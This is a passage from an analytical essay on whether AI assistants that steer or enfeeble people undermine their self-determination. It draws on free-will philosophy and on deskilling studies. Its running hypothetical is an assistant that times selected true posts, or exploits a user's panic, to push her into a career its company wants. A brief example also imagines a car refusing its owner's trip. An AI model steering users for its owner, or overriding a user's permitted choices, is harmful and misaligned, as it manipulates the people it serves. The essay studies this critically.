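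An addict who has wearily given up the struggle no longer has any wish that opposes the drug, so Frankfurt later added a requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he came to think that a free person must actively and wholeheartedly stand behind what she wants, as Ruth does.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at how someone's decisions respond to reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Matilda is enjoying a waltz so much that she wouldn't stop for $100, but she would for $1,000. Her decisions would make no sense if she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001. If she would stop for $1,000 or more, and for other reasons of similar weight, she is responsive enough to count as free, even if she wouldn't stop on hearing that her mother had been in an accident. She must also see herself as someone whose actions affect the world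 and whom others can fairly hold to account, and she must not have come to that view through brainwashing or trickery. Ruth's answer would have changed with the salary, and she learned to take responsibility for her decisions long before she had an assistant.

*Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* combines these ideas in the case of Ruppert, a car thief. He has reasons to steal the car, wants to be the kind of person who would, and would respond to reasons against stealing it if they became relevant. A compatibilist can conclude that he acts freely even though earlier events determined the theft. It would be odd to accept this about Ruppert but not about Ruth.

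But the assistant steers Ruth through her responsiveness to reasons, and its posts would have much less effect on someone who ignored reasons. So responding to reasons may make Ruth free in one sense, as Fischer and Ravizza argue, but it doesn't protect her from a company that chooses which reasons she sees.

### Physics and other possible lives

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, extends the objection to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The laws of physics already carry out everything people do, yet people still have to make decisions. The post argues that their decisions would be just as necessary with a superintelligence. It might foresee what someone will do, influence her action or act on her behalf, but she could still have her own influence over what is done.

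Unlike the laws of physics, Ruth's assistant responds to what she cares about. If she had cared more about her pupils, the laws of physics would have been the same, and she might well have stayed at the school. But the assistant would have detected how much she cared and shown her something else.

The post accepts that some influences would go too far, since a superintelligence might be able to change a person fundamentally. It therefore proposes a test that starts with every life story a person could have, under every possible set of influences. This collection depends only on the person, although what happens to her determines which story comes true. The test then excludes stories with improper influences, for example by keeping only those without superintelligent AIs or extremely skilled swindlers. Whatever she would decide across the remaining stories, taken together, counts as her legitimate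 decision.

Suppose Ruth goes into insurance in 60 of the 1,000 remaining stories, stays in teaching in 800 and does something else in 140. The test would then count strongly against the company, because the company got her to do something she would rarely have done otherwise. If she went into insurance in 480 stories and stayed in teaching in 520, the test would be largely inconclusive, because she could easily have chosen either career and a chance meeting might have decided it.

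It is hard to choose which stories to set aside. Ruth's move to insurance may fail the test if showing her true posts at carefully chosen moments counts as an improper influence, but it may pass if stories full of such posts stay in the collection. The test therefore can't settle whether honest steering is improper. The post suggests leaving that judgment mostly to the person herself, as she would decide within the stories, but someone has to choose some stories before she can be consulted in them. The test works better for influences that nearly everyone would rule out, such as rewriting a person's brain.

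Readers had already objected to an earlier version of the idea, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*. One pointed out that a person who puts a kettle on a stove clearly controls whether the water boils, even though she doesn't control every process inside it. Another argued that if an AI could always arrange the context so that he made whatever decision it selected, the immediate cause of his actions would still be inside him, but the ultimate cause would not.

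The author replied that after such strong manipulation the original person would no longer be present, so the decisions would not be hers. That may be true of someone whose brain an AI has rewritten. It is hard to believe of Ruth, who has the same memories and sense of humour on Monday morning as she had before she saw the post on Sunday night. The reply is also a major concession, because it implies that an AI could stop people from making their own decisions without killing them or giving them orders.

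### The $250 gift

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, presents a case that explains much of the disagreement. An AI wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She then earns $999,750, as forecast. Yudkowsky asks how much of this she achieved by her own strength.

On one view, she made 99.975% of the money and the AI contributed the rest. On the other, her effort made no difference, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted this and given her the full $1,000,000.

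Let $f$ be the AI's forecast of her earnings and $e$ the amount she actually earns. As long as the forecast is no higher than a million,

$$\text{gift} = 1{,}000{,}000 - f$$

$$\text{total} = e + \text{gift} = 1{,}000{,}000 + (e - f)$$

If the forecast is correct, the term in brackets is zero and the total is a million, however hard she is inclined to work. If she departs from the forecast, the total changes by the amount of the departure. For example, if she takes her $250 and then does no work, contrary to the AI's forecast, she ends up with $250.

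Each view is right about a different case. The first concerns what would happen if she worked less and the gift stayed the same. The second concerns what would have happened if she had always been less hard-working, in which case the forecast and the gift would have been different too. Yudkowsky defends the second view with the reasoning of people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, but ordinary cause and effect is enough to support it. If her upbringing had made her lazier, the AI would have seen evidence of this and given her more. Someone who takes both boxes can therefore agree that her wealth doesn't depend on how hard-working she is.

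Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that simply gives her $1,000,000, whatever it expects her to earn.

| She is disposed to earn | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 | $2,300,000 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it leaves more up to her because every dollar she earns adds to her total. The top-up also leaves something up to her if she would earn more than a million dollars, since the AI only ensures that she has at least that much.

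Now suppose an AI gives her $1,000,000 so that she ends up with exactly $1,999,750, having forecast that she will earn the rest. She gets the same gift as before and does the same work. But if she had been lazier, this AI would have given her more, so the total no longer depends on what she is like. A defender of the first view may find it strange to care about this, since the two AIs did the same thing and differed only in how they decided to do it. One reader put it more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. Researchers could test this without inspecting the AI's reasoning, by giving it a range of simulated people and checking whether they all end up with the same amount.

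Prediction makes the case confusing. If the AI had waited until the end to make up any shortfall, she would have had a million even if she had unexpectedly stayed on the sofa, and nobody would say that the total depended on her work. The AI instead forecasts her earnings and pays in advance. This fixes the total just as firmly, yet every dollar she earns still seems to make a difference.

The same thing happens with the open evening at the insurance firm. Ruth, Tom and Aisha responded differently to the three items the assistant could show them.

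| Chance of going | Ruth | Tom | Aisha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the salaries article | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Assistant steers each of them to go | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant steers each of them to stay away | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When everyone sees the same article, their chances of going differ by up to 60 percentage points depending on what they care about, and the company's wishes have no effect. When the assistant steers them perfectly, those differences disappear, and the chance of going shifts by 60 points depending on what the company wants. Each person still decides whether to go and has a sensible reason.

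The example is unusually neat. If a fourth colleague loved teaching so much that no message could interest her in insurance, she would stay away whatever the company wanted. Steering makes the outcome independent of people's values only when the steerer's messages are strong enough to overcome the differences in those values.

Yudkowsky accepts that people don't always need an outcome to depend on them. Someone trying to cure cancer would not mind if an AI cured it first, but she might mind if an AI had fixed in advance how her life would go. This seems right to me, because many people want their career and marriage to depend on their character, while few want that for their water supply.

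### Professor Plum and the goddess

Philosophers who reject compatibilism have invented other cases in which someone arranges a person's choice. Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder, which De Marco and Cyr summarise in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In all four, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill a person called White, and he meets compatibilists' conditions for being free.

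1. Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. Without this, he would not have decided to kill White.
2. The neuroscientists programmed Plum long ago to reason in this way.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that taught him to reason in this way.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum, but earlier events and the laws of nature determined that he would reason in this way.

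In a thought experiment by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button that causes a man named Plum to decide to commit murder, and Plum does not seem responsible. Pereboom then describes a series of cases, ending with one in which Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. He argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the last case either. If that is right, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

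Alfred Mele offers a case with only one step. The goddess Diana wants an event to happen in 30 years. She knows the state of the universe and all its laws, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, whose action will cause the event. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all. But if Diana's involvement makes no relevant difference, Bernie is in the same position as Ernie, and so is everyone else in a deterministic world.

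These arguments would be awkward for someone worried about AI to use. If they succeed and the world is deterministic, Ruth was never free, so the assistant took no freedom from her. To show that steering takes something away, its critics need to identify a difference between Ruth and people whom nobody steers.

Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, object that such arguments assume someone could predict a person perfectly, which determinism does not guarantee. If this reply worked, it might seem to help Ruth too, since no assistant will ever predict her perfectly. But De Marco and Cyr describe versions of the cases in which the victim has a small chance of fainting just before deciding. Plum seems no more responsible in these versions than in the original, so perfect prediction doesn't seem to matter.

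### Accepting that the manipulated person is free

Some compatibilists, including Frankfurt, reply that the manipulated person is still free. Frankfurt thought that even if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what he then did, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. In his view, it makes no difference whether those circumstances are natural or part of somebody's plan.

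Mele's case of Sweet Sally makes this hard to accept. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she is asleep, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who had worked to make himself wholeheartedly cruel. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him. On Frankfurt's theory, she is as responsible as Chuck, but many people judge that she isn't responsible.

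Michael McKenna makes the view more plausible by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. An open-minded person should be undecided whether Plum is responsible when nobody has manipulated him. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, she should also be undecided when the neuroscientists press the button. McKenna also points to real people who change radically without planning to, such as some new parents and religious converts. We don't normally conclude that their later decisions aren't theirs.

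Fischer has suggested that people who say a manipulated person isn't responsible may really be noticing that he lacks autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. Both sides could then be partly right about Ruth. Suppose she left her school in the middle of the spring term and her exam class did badly. Her pupils could reasonably blame her, since she knew what leaving would do to them and went anyway, but that wouldn't mean she was directing her own career.

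### Finding a difference

Other compatibilists agree that Sally isn't free but say she differs from people with an ordinary past. Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that anyone who replies this way must name a condition for responsibility that only some manipulated people fail to meet. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares two ways of doing so.

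"Bypassing" views say that Sally is not responsible because her new values bypassed her ability to examine and accept them. The same explanation covers Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her brain overnight. De Marco has defended bypassing views in a separate discussion of such cases, in which a natural force does what a manipulator would have done. But bypassing views can't explain why Ernie seems less responsible than Bernie, because Diana finished her work before Ernie had any abilities to bypass. They also give the company an easy defence, because Ruth spent three weeks examining the idea of working in insurance, using all the abilities she had.

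On "manipulator-focused" views, a person is less free because she is subject to someone else's will. Gideon Yaffe, for example, compares two people who grow up locked in a dark room and become docile. The first is there by bad luck, and the second is held by someone who wants him to be docile and would intervene if he began to turn out differently. Yaffe thinks the captor leaves the second person with fewer possible lives than the first has.

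This is close to Yudkowsky's second view, since both depend on what the influencer would have done if the person had been different. Together they suggest how steering differs from determinism. In a deterministic world without an assistant, a Ruth who cared more about her pupils would probably have had a different career. With the assistant in place, it would have shown her different posts, and she would have ended up in the same job. A compatibilist can therefore object to steering without objecting to causes in general.

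The manipulator doesn't have to stay around. De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally would seem just as unfree if the psychologists had died immediately after changing her values. They suggest that a skilled enough manipulator can plan in advance for all the ways a person might stray. The AI that hands over $250 and leaves has planned this way.

Views that focus on the manipulator can't explain why Natalie seems unfree, because a storm has no intentions. They can also make ordinary advice look sinister. On Robyn Repko Waller's version, people deserve less praise or blame for an action if someone else intended it and successfully intervened to bring it about. So if a friend suggests that Carl eat a chocolate bar because he has been cranky, and he does, Carl is a little less responsible for eating it. De Marco and Cyr object that Waller's conditions don't explain why Diana affects Ernie so much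 more than the friend affects Carl. The difference can be explained by what each influencer would have done in other circumstances. If Carl had been on a strict diet, he would have said no and the friend would have let it go, whereas Diana would have made a different zygote if the first one wasn't going to lead to the action she intended.

Waller and Yaffe also differ on whether the influencer must intend anything. An assistant trained only to raise its users' satisfaction might steer Ruth without anyone at the company intending it. Waller's conditions would then apply only if the assistant itself had intentions. Yaffe allows that something can keep a person on a particular course without intending to, so on his view the assistant could limit Ruth's freedom even if it had no intentions.

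### Five ways to treat Ruth

These accounts are easier to compare if the company does five different things.

- **Predicted only.** The assistant forecasts that Ruth will apply for the insurance job and does nothing about it.
- **Told the truth.** Ruth asks about jobs in insurance, and the assistant gives her the main facts for and against. It would give the same answer whatever it expected her to do next.
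- **Told selected truths.** The assistant shows her true posts that it has chosen and timed because they will get her to apply.
- **Weaknesses exploited.** The assistant knows that Ruth makes rash decisions when she panics. It holds back a real job offer until ten minutes before the deadline, when she has just had a terrible school inspection.
- **Outcome guaranteed.** The assistant has a way of getting her to apply that can't fail, and will use it if she is about to decide against applying. It never needs to, because she sees an advertisement in a newspaper and decides to apply by herself.

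The last column of the table shows whether Ruth would have ended up in a different job if she had cared about different things, assuming any steering would still have worked.

| | Frankfurt | Fischer and Ravizza | Bypassing | Manipulator-focused | Depends on her values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | Free | Free | Free | Free | Yes |
| Told the truth | Free | Free | Free | Free | Yes |
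| Told selected truths | Free | Free | Free | Less free | No |
| Weaknesses exploited | Free if she endorses her desire | Doubtful | Doubtful | Less free | No |
| Outcome guaranteed | Free | Free | Free | Free | No |

Nobody objects if the assistant only predicts Ruth's decision or tells her the full truth. When it exploits her panic, there is some reason to doubt that the choice was hers, even on accounts friendly to the company. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether Ruth, while panicking, would still respond to a good reason to wait. On bypassing views, an influence that gets around someone's judgement doesn't always make them unfree. An occasional craving for a snack hardly does, but a career decision made in ten minutes of panic is more serious.

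The case with the guaranteed outcome resembles one that Frankfurt published in 1969. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt was attacking the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his examples, someone acts for his own reasons, unaware that a backup would have made him do the same thing anyway. Many philosophers conclude that he is responsible, since the backup played no part in his decision. Yaffe's account would have trouble here, because even an unused backup leaves the person with fewer possible lives, so De Marco and Cyr suggest adding a requirement that the manipulator actually intervene. The table uses Yaffe's account with this requirement added.

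But even if Ruth decided freely, she didn't determine whether she would end up in insurance, because the assistant had already made sure she would. Similarly, suppose a governing party is ready to falsify the count if it loses an election, but it wins honestly. Every voter may have voted freely, and the result matches what most of them wanted. Yet the voters didn't determine who would govern, because the same party would have stayed in power however they voted.

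So she can choose without determining the outcome, even if everything Frankfurt says about responsibility is right. In the LessWrong discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one commenter draws a similar distinction. He imagines a superintelligence that arranges for him to sip his water at 10:04:22 rather than three seconds later, because this is very slightly better, and that arranges everything else in the same way. He thinks people in that world would have lost all control, though not necessarily their agency.

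The accounts differ most on steering people with selected truths, as Ruth's assistant did. Marcela Herdova lists signs that one person is another's tool, and nearly all of them fit Ruth. The company had an interest in her acting a certain way and secretly ensured that she did. She would not have acted that way without its influence, and she would have done something else if the company had wanted that instead. Another of Herdova's signs is that someone arranges a person's situation so that her own reasoning recommends only one option. Steering can therefore work through good reasoning rather than bypass it.

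The company could answer that any assistant has to select what to show. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people either face complex decisions alone and become overwhelmed, or get help from systems that let someone else control how their options appear. Ruth can't read everything written about careers, so an assistant that didn't select would be useless.

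The difference is whether the assistant picks the facts that matter most to Ruth's question or the facts that will produce the answer the company wants. One test is whether it would have shown her the same facts if the company had wanted her to stay in teaching. If it would have switched to the article about salaries instead, it was steering her rather than informing her.

An assistant might also steer people towards goals that depend on what each of them values. Suppose it worked out what Ruth, Tom and Aisha would each choose after hearing the best arguments from every side, and then timed its posts so that each of them did that. Ruth might stay in teaching while Tom left, and if Ruth had cared about different things, the assistant would have guided her somewhere else. She would do less of the work of deciding what to do, but her values would still affect where she ended up. This kind of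 steering would threaten self-determination much less than the company's, provided the assistant was right about what she would have chosen.

Most steered people therefore do still choose, as the objection says, and that may be enough to show that they are responsible for what they do. But steering that never failed would end their self-determination over every outcome the steerer cared about. Ruth's assistant gets the outcome it aims for 89% of the time, so she keeps some influence over her career, though less than the company has.

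## What does enfeeblement add to the risk?

Ruth's assistant steered her out of teaching but didn't weaken her abilities. She could still read a contract, compare two salaries and ask her mother for a second opinion. Enfeeblement is the loss of such abilities, or of the will to use them, through relying on AI. It can happen even if the AI is honest and nobody is using it to get a particular result. People could therefore lose their self-determination without any steering, and enfeeblement could also make them much easier to steer.

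### Skill, motivation and control

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a machine meets every human need, and people gradually forget how it works until nobody can stop it from breaking down. Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the story in *Human Compatible* to describe what could still go wrong if researchers learned to build AI that did what people wanted. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. This effort was necessary because the knowledge in a book is of no use until someone understands it. If machines could store the knowledge and also act on it, people would lose their practical reason to learn.

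Russell expects well-designed machines to advise people against becoming enfeebled, because the machines would understand that people value their autonomy. But people might overrule them. Any one person may see no point in studying for years to do what a machine already does, and if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy even though nobody chose that.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he argues that scientific curiosity doesn't come naturally to people and took thousands of years of culture to develop. Schools give grades and academies give prizes, he says, mostly because societies need competent people. If societies stopped needing competent people, he thinks this culture could decay very quickly.

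Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They define it as the erosion of know-how as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, which leaves humanity unable to govern itself. They add that people with no economic role would have few incentives to gain skills. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe how the process could reinforce itself. As AI makes the world faster and more complicated, relying on AI even more may be the only practical way to cope.

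In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) worries about "de-skilling", more in critical thinking, decision-making and caring for others than in technical knowledge. He assumes an AI that acts in everyone's best interests. He argues that once it makes better decisions than people do, choosing your own job or partner will lead to worse results and so seem irrational. In his account, people hand over control before they lose the skills, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the skills being lost first.

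These accounts all combine lost skill, lost motivation and lost control, but the three don't always occur together. Krook's main comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of a person's money and life. Britney Spears spent 13 years under one, and her father controlled her finances, work and daily schedule. Krook points out that she kept touring the world and performing complicated routines. She had lost control of her life but kept her skills and badly wanted control back, so she was disempowered without being enfeebled.

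In this report, "enfeeblement" doesn't include loss of control. If it did, the claim that enfeeblement threatens self-determination would be true by definition.

### Two worries about help

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky raises two worries about help from a much more capable AI. The first is that the help might be strong enough to break the link between a person's choices and a good outcome, as when an AI tops up a woman's earnings to a million dollars however hard she works. The second, and the only one about enfeeblement, is that people might believe the help is so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength.

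Suppose a father decides that his daughter's bakery must not fail. If he secretly pays friends to buy her unsold bread, she will still get up at four every morning and learn the trade, although the bakery would survive even if she didn't. If he instead promises to cover any losses but has no money, she may stop checking her accounts, and the bakery may close because of it. She is weakened only in the second case, where the bakery's survival still depends on what she does.

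To support the second worry, Yudkowsky points out that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, for example by giving them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. He adds that this doesn't happen to every such child and that genes matter too. This is an everyday observation rather than a study, and money is different from advice. But it suggests that help can weaken people even when it comes from someone who loves them.

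The second worry depends on what people believe, so an AI could try to avoid it by hiding how reliable its help is. Yudkowsky objects that people can want to actually direct their own lives, not just believe they do. The baker, for example, would have good reason to be angry if she found out who had been buying her bread.

### Steered, enfeebled, both or neither

A person can be steered without being enfeebled, and enfeebled without being steered.

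| | Not enfeebled | Enfeebled |
|---|---|---|
| **Not steered** | Leila does her own tax return and asks an AI to check her sums. | Omar has followed a navigation app for 15 years and can't cross his own city without it, but it takes him wherever he asks by the quickest route. |
| **Steered** | Ruth thinks carefully about a career change, using true posts that her assistant chose to get her to apply. | Daniel has asked an assistant about every purchase, quarrel and vote since he was 12, and it gives the answers its owner wants. |

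Omar has lost a useful skill, and he will have trouble getting around if his phone dies. But he still decides where to go, so he has lost very little self-determination. Most skills that people have given up to machines are like this. Few people can make their own shoes, for example, and this has no effect on who directs their lives.

Daniel's case would be worrying even if his assistant's owner wanted nothing from him. Suppose an honest assistant told him which job would suit him best, and he took it because he had never learned to compare two jobs. His life might match his tastes very well, because the assistant would know what he likes, but it would not depend on his considered choices, because he wouldn't be making any. Steering stops a person's considered choices from determining what happens, while enfeeblement may leave him with no such choices to make. An assistant can't fix that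 by being truthful or by giving up its own goals.

How much enfeeblement matters depends on which abilities people lose. The most important are the ones a person uses to decide what she wants, judge advice, and change an arrangement she no longer likes. Losing the ability to do mental arithmetic is less serious, unless she needs it to notice that someone is cheating her.

### How each makes the other easier

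Ruth talked to her mother and two colleagues before she took the insurance job. Suppose each conversation independently had a 30% chance of revealing that her assistant had been showing her a one-sided picture. The chance that at least one would reveal this is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If she had talked only to her mother, it would have been 30%. Daniel asks only the assistant, so his chance of finding out is zero unless he notices the problem himself.

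He is also less likely to notice. Someone who has compared a few job offers knows roughly what a normal salary is and which questions a recruiter should be able to answer. A person who has never done this has nothing to compare the assistant's answer with. If he did become suspicious, he would find it harder to leave, because he would have to start making decisions he has had no practice with.

Steering can in turn produce enfeeblement. A company that earns money when people consult its assistant has a reason to steer them towards consulting it more. The assistant might answer a question about a quarrel so completely that the user doesn't ring a friend, or it might remind him of times he ignored its advice and regretted it. With each extra conversation, the assistant gathers more data about him and he gets less practice at managing alone.

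People already ask chatbots about serious matters. Krook cites research in which people preferred legal advice from a language model to advice from an expert lawyer. He also cites a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that linked daily use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes, but he acknowledges that lonely people may simply use it more. These studies are evidence that people are willing to rely on AI, but only weak evidence that using it makes them dependent.

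Enfeeblement can also hinder whoever is doing the steering. The insurance firm wanted Ruth because she could do an analyst's work. It would gain nothing by steering Daniel into the same job if he couldn't do it, and if he had lost the will to act, he might not apply. Enfeeblement is most useful to someone who wants things that take people little effort, such as a vote, a purchase or continued obedience.

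### Advice that people nearly always take

Dependence can even replace prediction. Suppose Daniel is choosing between two flats and has a 95% chance of taking whichever one his assistant recommends. If the assistant's owner wants him to take a particular flat, the assistant can recommend it, and he will probably take it. The assistant doesn't need to know anything about his personality, mood or weaknesses.

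If a person follows advice with probability $r$ whichever option the adviser recommends, the adviser's power over the choice, measured as the gap between the best and worst messages, is

$$P(A \mid \text{recommend } A) - P(A \mid \text{recommend } B) = r - (1 - r) = 2r - 1$$

For Daniel, this gap is 90 percentage points. Ruth's assistant had a gap of only 60 points over whether she went to the open evening, and the assistant needed a perfect response model to use all of it. An adviser whose advice people follow 80% of the time would have the same 60-point gap without any response model.

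An adviser is less likely to succeed when a plan has many steps. If 20 decisions all had to go the adviser's way, the plan would work only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But an adviser can often repeat a rejected suggestion. If Daniel's two responses were independent, he would accept at least one of two identical suggestions 99.75% of the time.

An adviser could influence an election in the same way. Suppose one voter in ten follows an assistant's voting advice 95% of the time, and everyone else splits evenly between two candidates. The candidate the assistant recommends would get 54.5% of the vote, so the company behind the assistant could choose the winner by having it recommend the same candidate to every user. A rival assistant with as many equally loyal users could cancel the effect by recommending the other candidate.

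The example's main weakness is its assumption that people would follow bad advice as readily as good advice. If an assistant recommends a flat white every morning to a woman who always orders one, she will follow its advice nearly every time, but the assistant will have no power over her. A driver who obeys a navigation app at 95% of junctions won't obey it if it directs him into a lake. To measure an adviser's power, researchers have to vary the advice and see whether people still follow it.

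*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, at random. In the first experiment, people who could use the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than those without AI when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

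The difference between good and bad advice was therefore about 40 points, similar to what the neural network achieved in the two-button game. That network had to predict each player's next move, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot just gave an answer. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the effect. But the puzzles were tricky and unimportant, and had answers that an AI could be expected to know. People might resist more if a chatbot told them whom to marry. The experiments also measured how people behave when AI is available, not whether using it had made them worse at reasoning.

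The need to predict individuals is one of the weakest points in the argument that AI could end self-determination. If many people came to depend on AI advice, influencing them would require much less prediction. But the argument would then need more evidence that people will rely on AI for important decisions, and that they will keep doing so when the advice serves someone else.

People already depend on some advisers. A patient may follow her doctor's advice 95% of the time, and the doctor could probably get her to accept either of two treatments. She keeps her self-determination partly because she can ask another doctor and because doctors who abuse their patients' trust can lose their licence. She also consults her doctor only about her health, not about her vote, friends or job. An assistant that advised her on everything would dominate her, even if its owner never used it to steer her.

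### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, but still did some colonoscopies without it. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

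A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients, and these were experienced doctors. But the study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. The centres were also much busier afterwards, with 1,382 procedures in total compared with 795 before, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The study justifies a randomised trial, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse.

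*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic, tested whether AI stops people from gaining a skill in the first place. Fifty-two mostly junior software engineers worked on tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

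Engineers who handed the coding over to the assistant generally scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. The engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher partly because they were more curious. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the engineers who learned less might have caught up within a week of real work.

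In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the design of an AI tool changes its effect on learning, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints without revealing the answers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the books-only group.

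AI can also leave people more skilled. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After Go programs surpassed them, the players made markedly better decisions and tried more new moves.

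The Go result poses a problem for Russell's argument about motivation. Serious players know that programs can beat them, yet they still spend years studying with those programs. They have a reason to keep improving because tournaments pit people against each other and ban computer help. An accountant doesn't have this protection. If her employer cares only about the accounts, her skill may lose its value as soon as a machine can do them better.

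Most of the evidence on effort in ordinary work is still self-reported. Krook describes a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 319 people gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This might mean that trusting AI leads people to think less, or that they trust it most with tasks that need little thought.

None of this evidence covers a whole life. The programming trial took an afternoon at most, and the colonoscopy study covered six months. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with an AI adviser. The doctors and engineers had learned to think before they had AI, and could fall back on that. Russell's argument concerns people who never learned because their parents and teachers saw no reason to teach them. Short experiments can't show whether that will happen.

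### Choosing to delegate

One objection is that delegation can be a free and sensible choice. Krook cites a study of driverless cars in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Someone who gives up driving because of figures like these has used her judgement well, and she may also prefer to spend the time talking to her children.

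In reply, Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. He doubts anyone could say where to draw the line once machines are better at everything. But his example shows a loss of control rather than skill. A car that drove wherever she asked would make her worse at driving without deciding where she could go. There is a fairly natural line, though blurred in places, between letting a machine carry out a decision and letting it make one.

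Krook also argues that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy, and compares people who happily let AI run their lives with the "happy slaves" whom slave owners in the American South described. The comparison shows that being cheerful doesn't prove someone is free, but not that even a small loss of autonomy outweighs any reward. Most people would let a machine choose their route to work if it saved them ten minutes. Slaves also had no choice about their position, while the people who make this objection are defending a choice.

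I think a better reply is that people who freely choose to delegate can lose the abilities that made their choice free. Leila can stop asking an AI to check her tax return whenever she likes. If she let it manage all her money for 20 years, she might still have the legal right to take over, but she would no longer know how to. She might have made the original decision freely without knowing that it would be hard to reverse. Russell's point about collective effects also applies, because someone who freely decides not to learn medicine doesn't decide that nobody else will learn it.

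### New skills for old

People have often lost old skills and gained more useful ones. Few office workers can take shorthand, but most can use a spreadsheet. The Microsoft survey found this kind of shift, with people doing less of the original work and more checking and combining of the AI's output. Someone who directs ten AI systems may have more influence over what happens than someone who writes every line of a program.

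But checking work usually requires some of the skill needed to do it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between the two groups was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), which is the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. A company could therefore employ many people to check its AI's work, few of whom would notice if it was wrong.

It is also unclear whether there will always be a new skill to learn. In *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, Liu (2026), a recent graduate, compares learning to a bet that the future will reward it. He argues that earlier technologies left people other ways to contribute, whereas AI may outdo people in almost every field. When he uses AI to write code, he feels like a supervisor who is needed less and less. His essay is a personal account and doesn't measure anything, but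 it shows how someone could lose the motivation to learn before losing any ability.

### Learning again

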